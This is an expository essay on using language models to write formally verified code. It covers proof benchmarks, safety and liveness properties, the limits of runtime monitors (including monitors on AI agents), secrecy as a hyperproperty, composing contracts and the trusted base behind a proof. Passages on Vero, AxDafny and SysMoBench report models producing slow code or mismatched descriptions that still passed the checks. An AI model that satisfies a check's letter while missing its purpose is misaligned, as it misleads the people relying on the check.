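At the start, r is x and q is 0, so the invariant x = r + y × q becomes x = x + y × 0, which is true. Each pass changes the right-hand side to (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which equals r + y × q, so the invariant stays true. The loop stops when r is less than y. Together, this condition and the invariant are the postcondition. To prove that the loop stops, the programmer must also name a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. Here, r is such a quantity if y is greater than zero.

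Once someone supplies the invariant, the rest is school algebra. Finding an invariant can take insight, and much of what models do in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) and Verus (a verifier for Rust) is find invariants and intermediate results called lemmas.

### Proved, counterexample or unknown

Verifiers usually pass the verification condition to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The verifier asks for values that would make the verification condition false. The solver can give three answers:

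- **No such values exist.** The condition is true for every input, and the verifier reports that it has proved the code correct.
- **It finds some values.** These are a counterexample. If the function above began with `if x ≤ y` by mistake, the solver could return x = 0 and y = 1, for which the function returns 0.
- **Unknown.** The solver ran out of time or could not settle the formula.

Better solvers can't eliminate the third answer, because no program can settle every formula that involves adding and multiplying whole numbers. Developers therefore set a time limit. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), for instance, describes a system for C code that uses two solvers and allows eight seconds for each condition.

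A counterexample doesn't always reveal a bug either. The verifier relies only on the invariant to describe what a loop does. If the invariant for the division program were only r ≥ 0, the solver could return x = 7, y = 2, q = 0 and r = 0. These values satisfy the invariant and break the postcondition, but the program never reaches them. It correctly ends with q = 3 and r = 1, so the invariant needs repair.

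### Finding a proof and checking one

The verification condition depends only on the code and the contract, so a verifier gives the same result no matter who or what wrote the code.

A proof assistant such as Lean contains a kernel, a small program that checks each step of a finished proof. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system that uses Anthropic's Fable 5 to search for Lean proofs. For the hardest proofs, a single search used more than 300 agents. To accept the result, the system only had to run Lean on the final file and confirm that the theorem was unchanged and that the proof used only permitted assumptions.

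SMT solvers need less help than proof assistants but handle a narrower range of mathematics. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, solvers are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day on access rules for stored data, while proof assistants can handle almost any mathematics but have traditionally needed experts and a lot of tedious work. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file, but a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*.

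Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, he argues, bugs cost less than such a proof. Language models are now learning to write proofs, which makes proofs much cheaper. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also expects more demand for proofs, since he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He thinks the main difficulty will then be writing the right specification.

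I find no gap in the part about invalid proofs, but a checker can't do anything about missing ones.

When a model finds no proof, the code may be wrong, or the model may have stopped too early. In one of Serbanuta and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lowest effort setting gave up on ten theorems about working code, after about two minutes each. At its two highest settings, it proved all ten, so a developer who had treated giving up as a sign of a bug would have rejected correct code.

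Ganguly and colleagues avoid this mistake by recording whether each statement was proved, disproved or left unresolved. On NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 verification conditions, EasyProver proved 588, disproved 9 and left 3 unresolved. On a harder set the researchers generated, it left 943 of 1,997 statements unresolved after up to 30 minutes each. Some of those may be false, but a failed search doesn't show which. The researchers can also test a statement on random inputs first, because finding a counterexample that way takes much less computation than a long search for a proof that doesn't exist.

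Missing proofs also affect the cost of a handoff. In the formula from the previous section, the pass rate p now counts only attempts in which the code is correct and somebody finds a proof, so a cheap model that usually writes correct code can still have a low p.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof (*A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025). The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts. At least one of the nine succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% of them, respectively. The models wrote code easily and had more trouble with the proofs.

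These figures are now far out of date for short programs. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a correct solution. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, produced a successful Verus proof for 13.95% of them on the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company verifies code for customers, had translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

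Part of the improvement came from letting the model revise its proofs. The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Those proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen some of them, but that can't explain why so many first attempts failed and later ones succeeded. *Eureka* (2026) reports a similar gap on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. General-purpose models proved at most 19.6% with 128 attempts each, while agents that revised their work using Lean's error messages all proved at least 84.7%. The agents also differed in other ways, so feedback may account for only part of that gap.

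Cheap models can now find many of these proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues gave several models the same ten theorems at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons:

| Model | Proved, low effort | Proved, high effort | Proved, maximum effort | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.59–$7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.20–$3.57 |
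| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.39–$0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.44–$1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.17–$0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the models precisely, but the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Sol did at least as well as Haiku 5.5 for slightly less money. The researchers then ran the whole benchmark again with GPT-6 Luna first and Opus 5.5 as a fallback. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, although the cost of some Luna sessions wasn't recorded. The median proof took 32 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for Opus alone.

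Larger systems remain difficult. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) took six verified Rust projects and removed the lemmas that supported their main results. With a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of 60 results without any of the original lemmas, and GPT-6 Luna proved 49. The researchers also made easier versions of each task by restoring parts of the original proof. Counting all these versions, both models reliably solved only 35%, because the longest proofs have the most versions and both models failed on most of those. Luna's runs cost $162 in total and Sol's $768.

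In all these 2026 tests except some of those in *Eureka*, the code already existed and the model only had to prove it correct. An implementer that receives just a specification has to write the code too. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 Lean projects with several modules each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Its failures were concentrated in the hardest projects, where many specifications depend on the same few missing invariants. An average project has 63 specifications, so the agent would have completed almost none if its failures had been spread evenly. OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-5.5.

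For single functions, the results are better. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), agents wrote and proved code for CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. They succeeded on up to 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications, but the researchers judged the specifications arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post, reports that a small model (30 billion parameters) running on a desktop computer met 25 of 26 specifications in SPARK, a verifiable version of the language Ada.

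The agent in *AxDafny* (2026) verified 92.7% of the Dafny programs in DafnyBench, which provides the code and leaves out only the proof hints. When the agent also had to write the code, it verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. The researchers translated those 52 solutions into Python and ran the contest's tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. Python's slowness may explain some of the failures, but the agent also had no reason to write fast code if the specification required only correct answers. In *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one because it was easier to prove correct, and the checker accepted it.

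## Which properties can be specified and checked

A specification's author can rule out correct but slow programs by adding a step limit to it. Other requirements, such as keeping a value secret, don't fit into an ordinary contract. Whether a property can be specified and checked depends largely on what a violation looks like. Some violations show up partway through a single run, some only in a run that never ends, and some only when somebody compares several runs.

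### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of states that a program passes through. A safety property forbids something, such as reading the result of the sorting job before the program reaches the state `done`. A violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as the sorting function finishing. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the required event could still come later.

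Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat every run as infinite, by repeating the last state of a program that stops, and they treat a property as the set of runs that have it. A property P is a safety property if

for every run outside P, some finite beginning of that run has no continuation in P.

It is a liveness property if

every finite sequence of states has a continuation in P.

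Partial correctness is a safety property, in a sense unrelated to harm, because a program violates it at the moment it stops with a wrong result. Termination is a liveness property, and total correctness combines partial correctness with termination.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property combined. To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P. S is a safety property, because any run outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside S. L is a liveness property, because any finite beginning has a continuation in P or, if it has none, all its continuations are outside S. A run that is in both S and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both.

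The safety and liveness parts of a property need different proofs. For Hoare's division program, the invariant proved the safety part, and the fact that r decreases with each pass through the loop proved the liveness part.

An author can often replace a liveness property with a safety property by setting a deadline. "The function finishes within 10,000 steps" is a safety property because a violation is visible at step 10,001. The deadline is usually closer to the requirement too, since a function that takes a century still satisfies "the function eventually finishes".

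### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has to judge each run by itself, because it can't see what the program might have done instead. It can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

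One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It switches from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program before any message goes out. In another example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing never takes a forbidden step.

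There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. It can limit a user's wait for a resource to 1,000 steps by halting the program at step 1,000, but it can't limit the wait to ten seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

The same limits apply to monitors for AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that may issue refunds only up to an authorised amount. A monitor can block a refund above that amount. If a contract requires that every request eventually get a response, the system can only report the contract as "active" while a response is outstanding.

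A monitor that can insert actions as well as halt the program could send the missing response itself. A verifier isn't bound by Schneider's result either, because it examines the code before the program runs and can draw conclusions about every run, including whether it ends.

### Why secrecy breaks the handoff

Some requirements apply to the whole set of runs a system can produce, rather than to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these requirements hyperproperties. Secrecy is the standard example, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

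Suppose a program holds a secret bit, h, and the expensive model specifies that the output must be 0 or 1, whatever h is. This permits four combinations:

| Secret bit | Output | Permitted? | Possible if the program outputs h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

If all four combinations of secret and output can occur, someone who sees the output can't rule out either value of the secret. If a cheap model writes `out := h`, only two of them can occur. The specification permits each run of this code, so a verifier proves it correct, even though the output reveals the secret every time. This example is simplified from one by Clarkson and Schneider.

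The cheap model's program is a refinement of the specification, meaning it is more definite and allows nothing the specification forbids. Refinement preserves every property of single runs, because if all the runs the specification allows have the property, so do all the program's runs. But secrecy in this example depends on certain runs being possible. An output of 0 hides the secret only if the program could also have produced 0 with the other secret, and a refinement may remove that run.

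This is a serious problem for handoffs, because specifications are meant to leave some choices to the implementer. Hoare concluded that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. That still holds, but the criterion now has to include secrecy.

The specification also has to state secrecy in a form that survives refinement. One such form is observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Removing runs can't break this rule, because it can't create a new pair of runs that disagree. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives the general principle that a condition survives refinement if it applies to all combinations of runs, but may not survive if it requires some further run to exist. However, the stricter rule also rejects harmless programs, such as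 one that ignores the secret and outputs the result of a coin toss.

A verifier for single runs can check the stricter rule with a technique called self-composition. The developer joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables:

`out := h; out′ := h′`

The postcondition is out = out′, which must hold for all values of h and h′. If we work backwards using the assignment rule from the previous section, it becomes h = h′, which is false when h is 0 and h′ is 1. The verifier therefore rejects the program, and its counterexample is a pair of runs. For a program that always outputs 0, the condition becomes 0 = 0. A developer without a verifier can run the program twice with different secrets and compare the outputs, but this checks only the secrets they try.

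Both checks cover only what the specification's author counts as an output. A program can also leak a secret through how long it runs or whether it terminates, and Clarkson and Schneider's version of observational determinism ignores leaks through termination.

Hyperproperties also occur outside security. Lamport and Schneider mention monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input gives a larger output. Similarly, a tax calculator shouldn't give a lower tax for a higher income, other things being equal. It takes two calculations to violate this rule. If the calculator is a plain mathematical function, an author can state the rule in a proof assistant as a theorem about any two incomes.

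### What Rice's theorem forbids

Even for single runs, no checker can give a correct yes or no for every program. Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Sorting shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts every list and finishes. Take any program M and any input w, and build this new program:

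`run M on w; ignore the result; sort the list with merge sort`

The new program sorts every list if M stops on w, and never returns anything if M runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore show whether M stops on w, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every M and w.

The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program is correct. It also allows a checker that accepts only correct programs, if it may reject some correct ones too. Rust's compiler does this with memory errors. It rejects some programs that would never misuse memory, because its rules can't establish that they are safe.

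Such rejections are often tolerable in a handoff because many programs meet the same specification, and the cheap model has to find only one that the checker accepts. If the checker can't verify a clever loop, the model can write a simpler one. The theorem is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to verify existing code and can't rewrite it.

### When correct components fail together

When several implementers share a job, each component's contract depends on what the other components do. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component an assumption about what the others supply and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. Preconditions and postconditions are the simplest case.

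Hoare's rule for joining two pieces of code used a single intermediate condition, R. If separate authors write the contracts, there will be two conditions, and the joint is sound only if

what the first component guarantees implies what the second component assumes.

Suppose a program has to find the second-highest score in an exam, from a list with at least two different scores. It uses two components:

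- The sorter accepts any list. It guarantees a list in ascending order with the same items.
- The finder assumes a list in ascending order with no repeated items. It guarantees to return the highest score below the top one, which it does by returning the last item but one.

Both components meet their contracts, but together they can return the wrong answer. If the scores are 90, 70 and 90, the sorter returns 70, 90, 90, and the finder returns 90 instead of 70. An ascending list can contain repeated items, but nobody checked this.

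A verifier that checks the whole program would catch this, because it tests the finder's precondition at every call. The mistake gets through when developers check the components separately, or when one of the contracts is in prose. This can easily happen. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a helper function in VibeOS, an AI-generated project, that reads four bytes from memory and relies on its callers to ensure that four bytes are there. The function's code is correct under that contract, but anyone who writes a caller has to know about it.

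Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between contracts. Each points to a different repair for the exam program:

- **A component guarantees too little.** The sorter could guarantee distinct items, but it would then have to drop repeated scores, which breaks its guarantee to keep the same items.
- **A component assumes too much.** The finder could accept repeated scores and skip every copy of the top one.
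- **The caller assumes too little.** The program could require distinct scores from whoever uses it, which moves the problem up a level.

Changing the finder is the best choice here, since two students can easily get the same score.

Lin and colleagues built a system that makes such repairs automatically. Each function in a C program has its own agent, which writes the function's contract. The agent starts with guesses at the contracts of the functions that its function calls, and adjusts when the real ones arrive. If it needs one of those contracts to guarantee more or assume less, it can request a change from the agent responsible.

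The largest test was a 20,000-line parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system proved all the goals about runtime errors, such as invalid memory accesses, in under six hours. An earlier tool, which works strictly from the lowest-level functions upwards, proved 58% of them in about 70 hours. But the new system left unproved about 9% of the conditions in the specifications its agents wrote. Some of the proofs about runtime errors may rely on those conditions, so the overall proof isn't complete yet.

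On two smaller parts of the parser, the agents proved 99.7% of the conditions in their specifications when they could make requests to each other. Without requests, they proved 81% with Opus 4.5 and 84% with Sonnet 4.6. On programs with short chains of calls, removing the requests made almost no difference.

Older models could barely write contracts that matched across functions. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write the specifications for chains of two to five Dafny functions. The best model succeeded on 2% of the programs within eight attempts, although models had verified more than 58% on single-function benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that a slightly weak postcondition could fail to establish the next function's precondition, and that the failure then spread along the chain.

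Unchecked joints become dangerous as their number grows. If a system has 20 joints and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

For a 95% chance that all 20 joints are right, each would have to be right about 99.7% of the time if errors were independent. They probably aren't independent when one model writes all the contracts, because the same misunderstanding can affect several joints. Without independence, joints that are each right 98% of the time could all be right with a probability anywhere from 60% to 98%. If the contracts are formal, a verifier can check every joint, so nobody has to estimate these probabilities except at the outer edge of the system. Lin and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, holds only if whoever calls the parser meets the preconditions of its entry functions.

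### When each component relies on the other

Components that run at the same time can each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose two agents are each writing half of a report, and each guarantees that it will eventually send its half if the other does. If both wait, neither half ever arrives. Yet neither agent has broken its contract, because the assumption in each contract was false.

*A Logical View of Composition* explains that this kind of circular reasoning is unsound in general, but sound for safety properties under some further conditions. For example, if each of two agents guarantees not to send a malformed message unless it has already received one, neither can be the first to send one, so neither ever does. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport build this argument into the contract by requiring each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption.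 Both guarantees then hold at the first step, and if they have held up to any step, they also hold at the next.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts between learning agents, but only for safety properties. For agents built on language models, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents, and it lists contracts between agents with unpredictable outputs as an open problem.

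### Limits on resources and probabilities

A limit on time or memory is easy to specify if it applies to every run. For example, the specification writer can add a variable that counts comparisons and a postcondition that limits its final value. A verifier can then prove the limit like any other postcondition.

An average is harder, because it usually depends on which inputs arrive. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item as a pivot, divides the other items into smaller and larger ones, and sorts both groups the same way. If the pivot is always the first item, sorting 1,000 different numbers takes about 11,000 comparisons on average when they are in random order, but 499,500 when they are already sorted. A correct proof of the random-order average would be little use to somebody whose lists are usually nearly sorted.

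A quicksort program that picks its pivots at random takes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort any list of 1,000 different numbers. The proof needs no assumption about the order of the list, only that the pivots are random. Someone specifying average speed can therefore ask for a method that supplies its own randomness, although an unlucky run can still be slow.

Limits on averages over many runs are also hyperproperties. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a service's mean response time over all its runs must not exceed one second. No single slow response violates this limit, because fast ones can offset it. Nearly one response in ten could take ten seconds if the others were almost instant. If that isn't acceptable, the specification should instead limit each response time, which is a safety property.

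A list of permitted outputs doesn't specify how often each should occur. If a specification only requires a coin-tossing program to return 0 or 1, a program that always returns 0 meets it. To require a fair coin, the specification must also state the probability of each output. Lamport and Schneider note that such requirements need a probability measure on the system, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible runs.

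When no proof is available, a developer can use the previous section's formula for random tests to set an upper limit on a program's failure rate. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, if real inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. This limit does not hold against an attacker, who can search for inputs that fail and submit only those.

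## What a passed check takes for granted

If a property is proved for every input, an attacker can't find an input that violates it, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a response to AI's ability to find and exploit bugs.

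The project started from existing tests. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes any string of bytes to the library. For an XML parser, the entry point might call the parser to read the bytes as an XML document. Whoever wrote that code had already written most of a specification, because the parser shouldn't crash no matter what the bytes are.

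Anthropic and Theorem turned this expectation into a theorem about each compiled program:

for every input b under 64 MB, running the program on b ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition in a program's code that the program tests as it runs. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

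Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Both that article and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, put the total length at about 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, which establishes much more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but nobody needs to, because the kernel checks every step.

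A bug that can crash a library makes the theorem about it false, so trying to prove the theorem can expose the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (an access past the end of a block of memory) in the XML library libexpat. Where a library needed a fix, the theorem is true only of the fixed version. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove, and has invited others to verify the work.

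### What the 239 theorems leave out

The theorems are about particular programs in a particular environment, and a developer who uses one of the libraries may be outside it in several ways:

- **Other functions.** A theorem covers the code that its entry point can reach. The rest of the library may still have bugs.
- **Other processors.** The programs use the instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. Compiling the same library for an ordinary x86 laptop produces a different program, which the theorem doesn't mention.
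- **Threads and dynamic linking.** Each program runs as a single thread, and all its code is in one file. Many real applications run several threads at once and load their libraries when they start.
- **The operating system and the hardware.** The proofs assume a fixed amount of memory, a Linux that behaves as the researchers' model describes, and a processor without faults.

The theorems also don't require the output to be correct. OpenNET reports that Claude proved more for one piece of code, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation meets RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib compression format.

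### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable. The table divides it into six parts and gives one way each could make the sorting job go wrong.

| Part | What has to be right | How the sorting job could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem statement and the definitions it uses | The definition of "ascending" compares only the first two items |
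| Model of the language and machine | The rules for what each instruction does | The rules treat integers as unlimited, but real ones overflow |
| Translation | The step from the real code to the version in the proof | The translated version leaves out a special case for long lists |
| Axioms | Whatever the proof assumes without proving it | An axiom states that the merging step always works |
| Proof kernel | The program that checks each step | The kernel accepts an invalid step |
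| Unverified surroundings | Everything that runs alongside the proved code | The code that reads the list from a file drops the last item |

The check would pass in each case. Most of these parts have failed in real projects, and some of the failures would have been easier to notice than others.

#### Specification

Succinct, which builds cryptographic proof systems, found errors in the specification when it used Claude to formalise its own mathematics. The company had designed VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to certain proof systems, so that a proof reveals only that the claim is true. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the security argument, which was about 30 pages long. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean, and people then checked the definitions and statements against the paper.

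Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes two kinds of mistake that were easy to miss. Claude often reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every lock, there is a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock", but the two look very similar in symbols. Claude also defined attackers that were too weak, because they lacked information a real attacker would have had by a given round of the protocol. A proof that VEIL resists such an attacker could be valid even if VEIL were vulnerable to real ones.

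The proofs gave much less trouble, because Lean rejects a wrong one. They also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed that one protocol hid its secret perfectly when it did so only almost perfectly. Dalal adds that this makes no difference in practice. The whole formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times by hand. Most of the human work went into the definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of revision. Dalal recommends that people write the trusted base themselves and leave only the proofs to the model.

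#### Model of the language and machine

A proof about code relies on assumptions about how the code runs, and those assumptions can be wrong or too simple. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported a bug that had been in his binary search for the Java library for about nine years. He had followed a published algorithm that came with a correctness proof, but the proof assumed that integers have no maximum size. In a list of more than about a billion items, adding two positions to find the midpoint could overflow, and many merge sorts had the same bug.

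Researchers can test a formal description by comparing it with the system it describes. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. The proof can't show that the description fits CPython, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

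#### Translation

A person or a program also has to translate the code into the form that the proof is about. If a model does this by reading and rewriting the code, the result is the model's interpretation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives two examples from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models describe real systems in TLA+, a language for state machines. Both examples involve software that lets a group of servers agree on shared data.

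Claude had to describe Etcd's implementation of Raft, a well-known method for reaching agreement among servers. It returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. For ZooKeeper, the description had each server store the votes it receives in a set, so old votes stayed there. The real code uses a map, in which a new vote replaces the old one. Across frontier models, the descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

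A program that follows fixed rules is a safer translator. Its rules can also be wrong, but a wrong rule causes the same mistake wherever it applies, so correcting the rule corrects every case. Tolmach and Klaus suggest testing any translation that can run by giving it and the original the same random inputs, as the Anthropic project did with its Python interpreter.

The Anthropic proofs avoid most of this problem because they are about the compiled program itself. This also removes the compiler from the trusted base. If the compiler introduced a bug that could crash the program, the bug would be in the instructions the theorem describes, and the proof would fail.

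#### Axioms

Every proof assistant lets users state axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Some are standard mathematical principles. Others are placeholders for work nobody has done yet, and a carelessly written one can assume the claim being proved.

Succinct's SP1, a system that produces short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, has its own Lean proofs. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the code and listed what those proofs assume. Some assumptions are common in this kind of work, such as a correct Lean kernel and a correct translation of the official RISC-V specification. Others, specific to SP1, are that memory is consistent, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the mechanism connecting separately proved parts works. A similar connection between components failed in the exam program.

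#### Proof kernel

A kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, but Lean's kernel still had serious bugs in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, a famous open problem, states that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

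The cause was that the kernel failed to check some parameters of nested inductive types, data types defined partly through other types that contain them. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" that any program meets any specification. The developers issued a fix within an hour of the report, according to a postmortem by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

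This was the second such bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. The release notes for Lean (2026) treat it as less serious, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fool Lean in simpler ways.

Independent kernels reduce this risk. The checker nanoda, which is separate from Lean's kernel, didn't have the July 28 bug and would have rejected the false proof. But Kumar found a different bug in nanoda and showed that one proof could exploit both bugs, according to the notes for Lean (2026). A second kernel makes an accidental false proof very unlikely, since the same mistake would have to get past two different programs, but it protects less well against someone looking for bugs in both.

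A kernel bug is also easier to recover from than a wrong definition. Once the developers fix it, anyone can rerun the old proofs and see which fail.

#### Unverified surroundings

A proof covers only part of a program, and the rest is ordinary code. The compression library lean-zip is written in Lean, with proofs that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. According to jmason.ie (2026), Claude and AFL, a widely used fuzzer, ran it 105 million times in one test and found no memory errors in the library's own code, a strong result for a program that reads untrusted files.

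They did find two bugs outside the proofs. The module that opens ZIP archives had no theorems. It read the compressed size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it, so a malicious file could make the program fail by listing a huge size. The other bug was a buffer overflow in a C++ function of Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) points out that this bug matters well beyond lean-zip, because every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime is correct.

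Earlier studies found the same pattern. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs. In CompCert, a verified compiler, they found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Most came from wrong assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code. These results are evidence in favour of proofs, because the proved parts held up under testing that exposed bugs in the code around them. They also suggest looking for bugs first at the boundary.

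### What "checked in Lean" means

Companies now release large amounts of mathematics that they say Lean has checked. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out questions to ask before believing such a claim, especially when a model wrote the code. These questions apply equally well to proofs about software.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. He gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

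for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ looks right, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they might never notice a mistake that made it easier to prove.

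Sometimes the checked code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code settles the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think it does.

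Even an expert may be unable to read the statement in a reasonable time. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

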